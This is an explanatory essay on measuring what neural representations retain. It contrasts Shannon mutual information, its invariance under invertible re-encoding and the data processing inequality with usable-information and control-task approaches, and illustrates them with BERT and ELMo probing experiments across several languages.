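# Shannon information and usable information as measures of what a representation retains

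## Entropy, mutual information and why re-encoding leaves them unchanged

In machine learning, a representation is the vector, or set of vectors, that a model computes from an input. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, turns each word of a sentence into a vector of several hundred numbers, and the later stages of the model use only those vectors. Researchers want to know what information the vectors retain. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, give the example of the word "love", which is the subject of "love is blind" and the object of "greed can blind love". Researchers might ask whether someone could tell which of the two it was from BERT's vector for "love" alone.

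Mutual information is a standard measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Scrambling either quantity in a way that can be exactly reversed leaves their mutual information unchanged, however hard the reversal is. Researchers disagree on whether this property makes mutual information the right or wrong measure of what a representation retains.

### The basic quantities

R is the representation, and T is the label, the property an observer tries to read from R. For example, R might be BERT's vector for "love" and T the word's part of speech.

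The entropy of the label is the observer's average uncertainty about it, in bits, before seeing anything else:

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the paper that founded the subject, Shannon (1948) works through a source that emits the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Its entropy is 1.75 bits. The code 0, 10, 110, 111 uses an average of exactly 1.75 binary digits per letter, so in this case the entropy equals the average length of the best code. Sixteen equally common part-of-speech tags would have an entropy of 4 bits. Pimentel and colleagues estimated an entropy of 3.61 bits for the sixteen tags in their English data, which is lower because some tags are more common than others.

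Conditional entropy, H(T|R), is the uncertainty about the label that remains, on average, for an observer who knows R. Mutual information is the difference:

I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

Shannon illustrates both with a noisy line that carries 1,000 binary symbols per second, with 0 and 1 equally likely, and gets one in a hundred wrong. A received 0 then leaves a 1% chance that the sender transmitted a 1, and the conditional entropy is 0.081 bits per symbol. The line therefore delivers 0.919 bits per symbol, or 919 bits per second. Shannon explains that this is less than 990, the number of symbols that arrive intact each second, because the receiver does not know where the errors are. If the noise were so heavy that the output had nothing to do with the input, half the symbols would still be right by chance. Counting correct symbols would then give a rate of 500 bits per second, even though the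 receiver could do equally well by flipping a coin. For the same reason, the percentage of correct answers obtained from a representation does not measure its information in bits.

These definitions use the true probabilities p(t|r), which researchers don't know, so in practice they train a probe, a classifier that predicts the label from the representation while the model that produced the representation stays frozen. For example, a probe might be a small network that maps BERT's vectors to part-of-speech tags. It outputs predicted probabilities q(t|r). Its cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ q(t|r) over the true labels, which is the average number of bits needed to encode each label with a code built on the probe's predictions. A probe that always gives the correct tag a probability of 0.8 has a cross-entropy of 0.32 bits.

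Cross-entropy and conditional entropy stand in a simple relation, which Pimentel and colleagues set out:

cross-entropy = H(T|R) + average KL divergence between p(t|r) and q(t|r)

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures the mismatch between two probability distributions. It is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. Apart from sampling error on a finite test set, a probe's cross-entropy therefore never falls below the true conditional entropy, so H(T) minus the cross-entropy is a lower bound on the mutual information I(T;R). A better probe gives a tighter bound.

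The same kind of split appears when a network learns to classify. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, 2025) analyses the cross-entropy loss, averaged over the whole data distribution, of a feedforward network whose activities are slightly noisy. One part of the loss concerns decoding, or how well the output stage estimates the category probabilities from the last layer's activities. The other part concerns coding, and the network minimises it by maximising the mutual information between the categories and those activities. An idealised classifier therefore maximises mutual information as one part of minimising its loss, but mutual information does not measure the other part, the fit of the decoder.

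### No computation can add information

The data processing inequality is the theorem that, for any function g,

I(T;g(R)) ≤ I(T;R)

The function g could round the numbers, delete half of them or pass them through another layer of a network. The proof starts with an observer who has R and can therefore compute g(R). Knowing both leaves the same uncertainty about T as knowing R alone, so H(T|R) = H(T|R, g(R)). Taking R away from that observer cannot lower the uncertainty, so H(T|R, g(R)) ≤ H(T|g(R)). Subtracting each side from H(T) gives I(T; R) ≥ I(T; g(R)).

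Now let g be invertible, which means that some function g⁻¹ recovers R exactly from g(R). Applying the inequality to g gives

I(T;R) ≥ I(T;g(R))

The recovery is itself a computation, so the inequality holds for g⁻¹ as well:

I(T;g(R)) ≥ I(T;g⁻¹(g(R))) = I(T;R)

I(T;g(R)) is both at most and at least I(T;R), so the two are equal. This holds for any g that has an inverse on the values of R that actually occur, however long that inverse takes to compute.

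Shannon used this two-way argument for entropy in 1948. He fed the output of an invertible encoder into its inverse. Entropy cannot rise at either stage, and the final output is the original message, so the encoder's output must have the same entropy as the message. Pimentel and colleagues apply the argument to BERT. They assume that no two words in context ever receive exactly the same vector. Setting aside the limited precision of computer arithmetic, they consider this assumption mild because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors. Under that assumption, one could recover a sentence from its sequence of vectors, so the vectors must hold exactly as much information about the sentence's syntax as the sentence does.

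For discrete variables, the invariance can be seen more directly: an invertible g only renames the outcomes, and entropy and mutual information depend only on probabilities. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, give the example of four equally likely outcomes, which can be labelled 0, 1, 2, 3 or 00, 01, 10, 11 without changing their probabilities. They also argue that the invariance follows from what information means. If information is a reduction in uncertainty, it should depend on how many possibilities there are and how likely each is, and it would be incoherent to feel sure of tomorrow's temperature in Celsius but unsure of it in Fahrenheit. They prove that certain familiar properties of mutual information, including invariance, cannot all hold when information is divided among several sources, and they regard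 invariance as the least negotiable of the conflicting properties.

A few years after his first paper, Shannon used this invariance to define information itself. *An Information Theoretic Condition for Perfect Reconstruction* (2024), a review of that later theory, identifies the information in a variable with the class of all variables that can be reached from it by reversible encoding. Under this definition, R and g(R) represent the same information, not just equal amounts of it.

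### Continuous representations

A network's activations are usually treated as continuous quantities, and for those the invariance needs a second look, because the continuous version of entropy does not have it. Differential entropy replaces the sum in the definition with an integral over a probability density, h(R) = −∫ p(r) log₂ p(r) dr, and a density depends on the units. Stretching a variable to twice its length halves its density everywhere and adds one bit. In general, for a smooth invertible g,

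h(g(R)) = h(R) + E[log₂ |det J(R)|]

where J is the matrix of partial derivatives of g, its determinant is the factor by which g stretches a small volume around a point, and E stands for the average over all values of R.

Mutual information is symmetric in its two variables, so it also equals h(R) − h(R|T), the uncertainty about the representation minus what remains once the label is known. Re-encoding shifts h(R) by the average of log₂ |det J(R)| over all cases. Within the cases that share a label t, the entropy shifts by the average over those cases, and averaging these shifts over all labels gives the overall average again. Both terms therefore shift by the same amount, and their difference does not change. Shannon noted that continuous entropy is relative to a coordinate system, but that rates of transmission are not, because they depend only on a difference of two entropies.

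Suppose the label T is a fair bit, and R is uniform between 0 and 1 when T is 0 and uniform between 1 and 2 when T is 1. Then h(R) = log₂ 2 = 1 bit and h(R|T) = log₂ 1 = 0, so the mutual information is 1 bit. Dividing R by four lowers both entropies by 2 bits, to h(R) = −1 and h(R|T) = −2. The two changes cancel in the difference, so the mutual information is still 1 bit. Differential entropy can be negative, as it is here, so it is not a count of anything stored.

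When the label is discrete, as a part of speech is, a continuous representation poses little difficulty. The expression H(T) − H(T|R) contains only entropies of the label, and the two-way proof above holds whether or not R is continuous.

Re-encoding can change quantities that use a variable's numerical layout. Variance changes with the units, and Matthias and colleagues point to principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most and so depends on the scale used to record each variable. A linear classifier multiplies coordinates by weights and adds them up, so its results also depend a good deal on which numbers stand for which outcomes.

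### Two bits, plain and scrambled

Let X1 and X2 be independent fair bits, and let the label be X1. Representation A is the pair (X1, X2). Representation B is the pair (X1 xor X2, X2), where xor gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. There are four equally likely cases.

| X1 (the label) | X2 | Representation A | Representation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
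| 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

One xor computes B from A, and the same operation recovers A from B, since (X1 xor X2) xor X2 = X1. The label has an entropy of 1 bit, and either representation determines it completely, so I(T;A) = I(T;B) = 1 bit. In B, however, neither coordinate alone gives any information about the label. The first is 1 half the time whatever X1 is, and the second is independent of X1, so recovering the label requires both.

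Suppose both representations are given to a linear classifier, here a logistic regression. It computes a score s = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + c from the two coordinates b₁ and b₂, and predicts that the label is 1 with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). On A, setting w₁ = 20, w₂ = 0 and c = −10 gives the correct label a probability of 0.99995 in every case, for a cross-entropy of 0.00007 bits. Scaling up w₁ and c together brings the cross-entropy as close to zero as one likes, so the classifier can recover the whole bit.

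On B its best prediction is one half, always. The label is 1 at the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the scores are w₁ + c and w₂ + c. The label is 0 at (0, 0) and (1, 1), where the scores are c and w₁ + w₂ + c. Both pairs of scores have the same average, m = c + (w₁ + w₂)/2, so no choice of weights can raise the scores of the first pair without raising those of the second pair by the same total. The loss at a point is log₂(1 + e⁻ˢ) if the label is 1 and log₂(1 + eˢ) if it is 0. Both curves bend upwards, so the average loss over a pair is at least the loss at the pair's average score. The cross-entropy over all four cases is therefore at least

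½ [log₂(1 + e⁻ᵐ) + log₂(1 + eᵐ)]

which is smallest at m = 0, where it equals exactly 1 bit. To reach that minimum all four scores must be 0, and a score of 0 is a probability of one half. An observer with no representation at all would also pay 1 bit per label, so this classifier gains nothing from B.

The zero depends on this classifier and this loss, and small changes to either will change it. A straight line can put three of the four points of B on the correct side, so a researcher who chose the line with the highest accuracy would report 75% on B and 100% on A. An observer free to choose the probabilities assigned to each side of that line would gain about 0.31 bits. A network with one hidden layer of two units can recover the full bit from B. The result also depends on the label. If the label were X1 xor X2, B would be the easy representation and A the hard one, so neither is scrambled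 in itself.

A single xor of two bits is easy to compute, but *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes the same situation with an encoding that is hard to undo. Suppose that someone intercepts an opponent's encrypted messages. In Shannon's sense, the messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because unlimited computation would decrypt them. With RSA, a widely used encryption scheme, and a known public key, one can in principle compute the plain text from the encrypted text and the reverse, so the two have the same mutual information with any label. A person or a learning algorithm will still predict the label far better from the plain text.

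### What the invariance was for

Shannon wanted to find the limits on reproducing at one place a message selected at another. He was not trying to describe what a reader gets out of a text, and he set the meaning of messages aside as irrelevant to the engineering problem. A channel has a capacity, the greatest rate at which it can carry information. Shannon proved that if a source's entropy per second does not exceed the capacity, an engineer can send its output with as few errors as desired, and that no method can do this if the entropy per second is greater than the capacity.

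A limit of that kind should not change under re-encoding, because the engineer designs both ends of the line and can build the receiver to undo any reversible code the transmitter applies. A figure that went up or down with the code would describe one design rather than the source or the channel, and an engineer could not use it to rule out a better design. Shannon separates distortion from noise on the same basis. If a channel always turns a given signal into the same received signal, and never turns two signals into the same one, the receiver can correct the distortion, "at least in principle", by applying the inverse. With noise, the received signal no longer determines which signal was sent. Noise therefore reduces mutual information, while reversible distortion leaves it unchanged, as a measure of what any receiver could recover should behave.

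Shannon's theory describes what can be decoded in principle, and doesn't measure how much computation decoding takes. He proves that good codes for noisy channels exist by averaging over a large collection of random codes, without constructing one. He does touch on computation in one example. A machine that calculates the digits of π has zero entropy because its output is fully determined, and no channel is needed to send the digits because a second machine at the receiving end could calculate them. Shannon grants that this may be impractical, and suggests that the engineer could then treat the digits as random. This suggestion allows for an observer with limited resources, although his theory has no term for those limits.

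In *The lattice theory of information* (1953), Shannon also writes that a single concept of information could hardly be expected to account for all the possible applications of the field. Robert Fano, his colleague at MIT, recalled that Shannon disliked the name "information theory". *An Information Theoretic Condition for Perfect Reconstruction* quotes Fano as saying of the theory, "It's about the transmission of information, not the information".

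Unlike Shannon's engineer, someone who studies a representation can't assume that the network's later layers, or the program that uses its output, can invert the encoding. Xu and colleagues accept the data processing inequality as a limit on communication but argue that it suits machine learning less well. The inequality implies that the features a network computes from an image can't have more mutual information with the image's label than the raw pixels have, yet people train networks because a simple classifier does much better with the features. Defenders of Shannon's measure can reply that Xu and colleagues are confusing the information present with how easily it can be used, and that a measure that depends on the observer partly describes the observer as well as the representation.

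Researchers could take four approaches to reporting what A and B retain. The first is to report 1 bit for each, treating the linear classifier's failure on B as a defect of that probe and using the best probe available instead. Researchers who favour control tasks would first test how well the same probe can learn randomly assigned labels, so that the representation gets no credit for what the probe could have memorised. Those who favour V-information would state which predictors the observer may use and report how much the best of them gains, which for the logistic regression above is 1 bit from A and 0 from B. The fourth approach is to count the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations, including the bits needed to describe the predictor. By this count, B holds the same bit as A, but sending the labels takes more bits with B.

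## The case for Shannon information: always use the best probe

The logistic regression gained nothing from representation B, although B determines the label completely. One response is to attribute this to the probe. Pimentel and colleagues argue that if probing means estimating the mutual information I(T;R), researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex. They reject the usual advice in 2020, which was to keep probes simple, preferably linear, so that a probe's success would reflect the representation and not the probe's own learning.

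### Why a better probe gives a better estimate

A probe's cross-entropy exceeds H(T|R) by the average KL divergence between the true probabilities p(t|r) and the probe's probabilities q(t|r). Pimentel and colleagues derive this relation by multiplying and dividing by q(t|r) inside the logarithm. With E for the average over true pairs of label and representation,

H(T|R) = −E[log₂ p(t|r)] = −E[log₂ q(t|r)] − E[log₂ (p(t|r) / q(t|r))]

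The first term on the right is the cross-entropy, and the second subtracts the average KL divergence between p and q. Putting this into I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R) gives

I(T;R) = H(T) − cross-entropy + KL

The KL divergence is never negative. For a given r, its negative is the average of log₂(q/p) over labels drawn from p. The logarithm's curve bends downwards, so that average is at most the logarithm of the average of q/p. The average of q/p is Σ p·(q/p) = Σ q, which is at most 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. Therefore

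I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − cross-entropy

and the gap between the two sides is exactly the KL divergence.

Nobody can compute the gap, because it depends on the true probabilities p. But H(T) and I(T;R) do not depend on the probe, so if one probe's cross-entropy is 0.1 bits lower than another's on the same representation, its KL divergence is also 0.1 bits lower. Researchers can therefore tell which of two probes is closer to the true probabilities without knowing them. This holds however many layers or parameters the probes have. On B, the logistic regression shows only that the mutual information is at least 0 bits, which is true of any representation, while a network with two hidden units shows that it is at least 1 bit.

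The bound applies to cross-entropy over the whole distribution. A large probe can bring its cross-entropy on the training examples close to zero by memorising them, so researchers have to measure cross-entropy on examples the probe has not seen. A probe that has fitted noise will then score worse, and researchers will reject it because it predicts poorly, not because it is large.

Choosing probes only for their simplicity can give misleading results. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) compared BERT's vectors with one-hot vectors, which use a single 1 to identify the word and carry no other information. Under a strong enough preference for simple probes, the one-hot vectors almost always appeared to encode more linguistic structure than BERT's. The researchers call this result nonsensical. They explain that a word's identity is the best single clue to its part of speech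 and that a very simple probe can use little else.

Researchers still use simple probes to estimate mutual information. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, treats a logistic regression's performance as an approximation of the mutual information between a layer's vectors and the label. By the argument above, such a probe can at best give a lower bound, and on B that bound would be zero.

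### Encoded by the representation or learned by the probe?

John Hewitt and Percy Liang, who introduced control tasks in 2019, asked whether a probe's high accuracy means that the representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has just learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy because, in their view, learning the task from a representation is the same as finding the task's structure in it. For each new word, the probe receives only that word's vector. It may have learned from thousands of examples which vectors go with nouns, but this helps only if the vectors of nouns differ from those of other words. The probe's output is computed from the representation R, so by the data processing inequality it cannot carry more information about the label than R does.

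Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, reply with the same identity, rearranged:

cross-entropy = H(T) − I(T;R) + KL

They point out that a low cross-entropy can come from high mutual information or from a low KL divergence. They match high mutual information to a representation that is rich in knowledge and low KL divergence to a probe that has learned the task, and conclude that this dichotomy is valid.

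This reply is weak when researchers evaluate a single representation. The KL divergence cannot be negative, and when it is zero the cross-entropy equals H(T|R), so even a perfect probe cannot make a representation look more informative than it is. The reply is stronger when researchers compare two representations. One may get a lower cross-entropy only because its probe came closer to the true probabilities, and researchers could not tell this from the two scores.

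*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, distinguishes a property that a representation encodes from one that a probe can merely compute from it, and recommends simple probes where possible. Mutual information does not capture this distinction, since it is 1 bit for both A and B. Someone who believes that B encodes the label less well than A needs a different measure. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu et al., 2026) still treats Hewitt and Liang's question as open, because probes are trained on the correct answers.

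### Control functions and the gain

Many words have the same part of speech wherever they occur, so most of a representation's information about parts of speech may come from the word itself. To find out what context adds, Pimentel and colleagues compare the representation R with a control function c(R) that deliberately discards part of R.

Their control functions discard the context. They assume that BERT's vectors are all different, so some function, id, recovers the word from its vector. A look-up table, e, then assigns each word the same vector in every sentence. The control function is c(R) = e(id(R)). In practice, researchers don't have to compute id, because they already know which word they fed to BERT.

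The gain is the information that the representation has beyond the control:

gain = I(T;R) − I(T;c(R)) = H(T|c(R)) − H(T|R)

Suppose "love" were a noun in half its occurrences and a verb in the other half. Knowing only the word would leave 1 bit of uncertainty about its part of speech, so a contextual vector that removed this uncertainty would have a gain of 1 bit on that word.

Pimentel and colleagues prove that the gain equals a conditional mutual information, I(T;R|c(R)), which is the average reduction in uncertainty about T when an observer who already knows c(R) also learns R. By definition,

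I(T;R|c(R)) = H(T|c(R)) − H(T|R, c(R))

Anyone who has R can compute c(R), so H(T|R, c(R)) = H(T|R), and the right-hand side becomes the true gain. Conditional mutual information is never negative, so the true gain is never negative either.

Estimating it takes two probes, one trained on R and one on c(R). The estimate is the second probe's cross-entropy minus the first's, and its error follows from the identity for a single probe:

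estimated gain = true gain + KL of the control's probe − KL of the representation's probe

Apart from sampling error, an estimate from one probe is always too low. The gain is the difference between two such estimates, so it can come out too high if the probe on the control is weak, or too low if the probe on the representation is weak. Pimentel and colleagues therefore make both probes as good as they can.

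They also criticise the design of control tasks, but Zhu and Rudzicz found that the two methods share this weakness. If researchers score a control task by cross-entropy, its error is also a difference between two KL divergences, plus a constant. Zhu and Rudzicz then scored more than 10,000 probe settings by both the gain and the control-task criterion. The rank correlations between the two were 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. They describe the criteria as agreeing highly, because switching between accuracy and cross-entropy within one criterion gave correlations just as low. Still, with correlations this low, the two criteria will often lead researchers to choose different probes.

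### Eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues estimated the gain for multilingual BERT, a version of BERT for many languages. They used sentences in eleven languages from Universal Dependencies, a grammatically annotated collection. The first task was to predict a word's part of speech from its vector. The second was to predict a dependency label from the vectors of two words, one of which depends on the other. The label gives the grammatical relation between them, such as subject or object.

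One control used fastText, which learns a single vector per word from large amounts of text. Another used one-hot vectors, which contain only the word's identity. The probes were neural networks in which each hidden layer was half as wide as the one before. For every estimate, the researchers trained 50 probes with randomly chosen depth, width and dropout (a technique for reducing overfitting). They kept the probe with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data and reported its cross-entropy on separate test data.

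The table gives the results in bits. The two "left" columns show the best probe's cross-entropy on parts of speech. Small discrepancies in the gains are due to rounding.

| Language | Training words | Label entropy | Left with BERT | Left with fastText | Gain, part of speech | Gain, dependency label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 72,869 | 3.17 | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 | 0.13 |
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 3.33 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
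| English | 203,762 | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Finnish | 162,584 | 3.17 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.10 |
| Indonesian | 97,495 | 3.24 | 0.38 | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.36 |
| Korean | 295,899 | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 3.17 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 3.15 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| Telugu | 5,082 | 2.73 | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.00 | 0.23 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 0.05 |
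| Urdu | 108,674 | 3.23 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

In English, part of speech has an entropy of 3.61 bits. Given BERT's representation, 0.23 bits of that uncertainty remain, compared with 0.39 given fastText's. BERT's gain over fastText is 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the entropy. BERT has a clear advantage in only five of the eleven languages, and its largest gain, in Korean, is below 9%. Pimentel and colleagues infer that the word itself supplies most of the information about part of speech, which makes the task a poor test of what BERT encodes about context.

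Six of the estimated gains are negative (though Telugu's rounds to zero), but the true gain can't be negative. Anyone with BERT's vector could, in principle, work out the word and look up its fastText vector, so BERT's vectors must have at least as much information as fastText's. The Turkish estimate of −0.13 bits must therefore be an error. Leaving aside chance variation in the test data, the KL divergence of the BERT probe must exceed that of the fastText probe by at least 0.13 bits.

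Pimentel and colleagues attribute the error to limited training data, which makes it hard for a probe to learn to recover a word from BERT's vector. The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, since Marathi has a positive gain with about 3,000 training words and Finnish a negative one with more than 160,000. For Turkish, the rule of using the best probe would even justify replacing the 0.36 bits of uncertainty left by the BERT probe with 0.23, because a probe on BERT's vectors could recover the word, look up its fastText vector and apply the fastText probe. Researchers who allowed this combined probe would never report a negative gain, but they would have learned nothing new about BERT.

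The positive gains are also uncertain. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, point out that if each word keeps its own vector, fastText vectors and random vectors have the same true mutual information with the label, because both identify the word. Yet when Pimentel and colleagues gave each English word a fixed random vector, their best probe left 0.72 bits of uncertainty, compared with 0.39 for fastText. This 0.33-bit difference must be estimation error, and it is twice the English gain from BERT. When Pimentel and Cotterell later trained probes on increasing amounts of data, the results for random vectors slowly approached those for fastText, as the theory predicts, most clearly in English.

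The gains on dependency labels are positive in every language. In English, the label's entropy is 4.48 bits, of which 1.00 remains with fastText and 0.45 with BERT. The gain is 0.55 bits, or 12% of the label's entropy, and no other language has a larger gain. Pimentel and colleagues consider this a small improvement over a simple baseline, though BERT removes more than half of the uncertainty that fastText leaves. The task may also be too easy to show BERT's advantage. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues found a wide gap between contextual and non-contextual vectors when the probe had to work out the grammatical structure of a whole sentence.

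### The theorem on BERT and the sentence

The experiment measures how well probes perform, but Pimentel and colleagues also ask what they would find with perfect probes. Assuming that every vector is unique, they apply the two-way argument for invertible functions to prove that I(T;BERT(S)) = I(T;S), so BERT's vectors for a sentence S carry exactly as much information about the label T as S does.

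The assumption applies to individual vectors, so it also implies that the single vector for "love" identifies the whole sentence around it. With a perfect probe, the mutual information between that vector and the label would be I(T;S). A control that keeps only the word W has I(T;W), so the true gain is

I(T;S) − I(T;W) = I(T;S|W)

This is the information the sentence provides about the label once the word is known. BERT no longer appears in the formula, and any other model with unique vectors would have the same gain. A researcher with a perfect probe would learn how much context matters to parts of speech in Turkish, for example, but nothing about how BERT represents Turkish. Pimentel and colleagues accept this conclusion. They write that, under their definition of probing, looking for syntax in BERT's vectors is "nonsensical", because the answer is known in advance.

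The theorem also changes how to interpret probe scores. If two models both have unique vectors, their true mutual information with the label is equal, so any difference between their probes' cross-entropies is a difference in KL divergence. The method treats KL divergence as error and tries to eliminate it, so the two models will look more alike as the probes improve. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues agree in *Pareto Probing* that probing makes no sense on these terms, and add that searching only for the most accurate probe is ordinary research on taggers and parsers.

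Pimentel and colleagues support the uniqueness assumption by comparing BERT's vectors to random draws from a continuous space, which have zero probability of coinciding. But BERT computes its vectors by a fixed rule, which can map many sentences to the same vector however large the space is. Uniqueness was therefore plausible but unproven in 2020, although a 2025 result is directly relevant to it.

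Pimentel and colleagues conclude that research on probing should turn to "ease of extraction", since BERT may make the syntax of a sentence easier to use without adding to it. They do not define the term, but mention that work by Xu and colleagues may offer a formal definition. They explain that one obvious measure, the number of layers a probe needs, fails because a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region if the layer is wide enough. They also point to the amount of data a probe needs. To learn a table of random word vectors, a probe would have to see every word in the vocabulary, whereas better representations should make the probe easy to learn.

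### A ceiling and a test for absence

Mutual information still limits what any observer can extract. If a representation has 0.2 bits of information about a label, no probe or later layer working from that representation alone can obtain more. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) applies the same limit to whole models. A model computes its internal state from the input and its answer from that state, so its answer can't have more information about the correct answer than the input does. When the correct answer depends on context missing from the input, a larger model can't recover that context.

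The limit assumes that researchers measure the improvement from a fair starting point. Suppose that the label is a fair coin flip and the representation is unrelated to it. An observer who begins with 99% confidence in heads has an average loss of 3.33 bits per label. If the observer switches to even odds on seeing the representation, the loss falls to 1 bit, an apparent gain of 2.33 bits. Pimentel and Cotterell prove that an observer with imperfect beliefs cannot extract more than the true mutual information if its initial beliefs are at least as close to the truth as the average of its beliefs after seeing the representation. This condition excludes cases like the coin example. The bound of Pimentel and colleagues meets it because the bound starts from H(T).

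The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) uses the data processing inequality to motivate a search for encoders that maximise the mutual information between a representation and a signal of interest. However, any invertible encoder achieves the maximum, even one that scrambles its input, so this goal alone can't pick out a useful representation.

Mutual information also gives an exact meaning to the claim that a representation contains nothing about the label. If I(T;R) = 0, no probe can do better on average than predicting from the label frequencies alone. A single probe that reliably beats this baseline on new data therefore shows that some information is present. A probe that fails to beat it gives only a lower bound of zero, so establishing that no information is present requires knowing something about how the representation was made.

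Santoso, Fadil and colleagues (2026) construct such a case in *Isotropic Yet Undecodable*. Their encoder takes in a text and some unrelated random noise, and outputs only the noise. The resulting vectors have an ideal geometric shape, spread equally in every direction, but zero mutual information with the text, so no decoder can recover any of it. For trained encoders, Santoso and colleagues split a decoder's cross-entropy into the ambiguity of the input, the information the encoder lost and the decoder's own mismatch. A low total limits how much the encoder can have lost, but a high total could come from any of the three. In one experiment, they trained speech synthesisers on two frozen representations of corrupted text. The word error rate was 21.54% with the first representation, which must therefore have retained much of the text. It was 99.22% with the second, which may be because the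 representation had lost information or because the decoder could not use the information it retained.

Researchers face the same uncertainty when they probe a language model's knowledge. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) compares linear and nonlinear probes that use a model's last hidden state to predict which ingredients the model will avoid in a dish. Guessing from the base rates gives 77.4% accuracy, and the probes did only slightly better. When the researchers asked the model directly, its answers were more accurate than any of the probes. The model therefore had information that the probes missed, but that information may not have been in the last hidden state, because the model could draw on more than that one vector.

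## The case for control tasks: compare with random labels

If researchers always use the best probe they can find, a probe's failure shows little, because a better one might succeed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, raised the opposite concern, that a probe can succeed too easily. If a representation is lossless, meaning the whole sentence can be recovered from it, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. The probe could identify each word and reproduce the label that word had in training. It could do this even if the vectors numbered the words in an arbitrary order, so high accuracy on parts of speech does not show that the model did anything to separate nouns from verbs.

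Hewitt and Liang therefore proposed giving the same probe a second task, which it can solve only by memorising words.

### Random tags that stay with their words

Hewitt and Liang's main control task uses the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences that annotators have tagged with 45 parts of speech. The task assigns each word type, meaning each distinct word, one of the 45 tags at random, independently of the others. It draws the tags with the frequencies they have in the real data, so common tags stay common. Every occurrence of a word gets that word's random tag, whatever the sentence. If "love" draws the tag for adjectives, it is labeled an adjective both in "love is blind" and in "greed can blind love".

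The probe receives the same vectors as before and learns to predict the random tags. Learning that "cat" counts as a preposition does not help it with "dog", so it has to recognise each word from its vector and memorise that word's tag. On new sentences, its accuracy can't exceed the share of words that occurred in training, plus lucky guesses on the others.

Each word type gets one random tag, which all its occurrences share. Earlier experiments on how networks fit noise had given every example its own random label. A probe trained that way would do no better than chance on new sentences, so its accuracy would not show how well a probe can do from word identity alone.

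Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang want a probe to have high accuracy on the real task and low accuracy on the control task. They built a similar control for predicting dependency edges, where the probe has to find the word that a given word depends on. They randomly assign each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

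### The ELMo experiment

ELMo is a 2018 language model that computes a vector for each word in context, in two successive layers. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on the first layer's vectors for 39,832 sentences. The probes were either linear or networks with one or two hidden layers, each with 1,000 units by default. The table shows their part-of-speech results in per cent.

| Probe | Restriction | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
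|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | none | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | none | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers | none | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear | dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| One hidden layer | dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Two hidden layers | dropout | 97.4 | 94.1 | 3.4 |
| Linear | weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer | 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
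| Two hidden layers | 10 hidden units per layer | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

The three unrestricted probes score almost the same on the real task. Adding a hidden layer to the linear probe raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the control task. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the small gain on the real task may come from the probe's greater expressiveness rather than from anything in ELMo. Even the linear probe memorised enough to get 71.2% of the random tags right.

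Shrinking the hidden layers from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity a good deal and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, also raised selectivity at some settings. So did training on fewer sentences, because learning the real task takes fewer examples than learning thousands of arbitrary tags. On dependency edges, however, training on fewer sentences lost much of the real accuracy. No method worked over a broad range of settings.

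Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, was the most popular way of restraining probes at the time. It made the hidden-layer probes slightly less selective on parts of speech, and stopping training early had little effect. This is probably because both techniques aim to reduce overfitting, and memorising a word's random tag is not overfitting in the usual sense, since the tag remains correct when the word appears in a new sentence.

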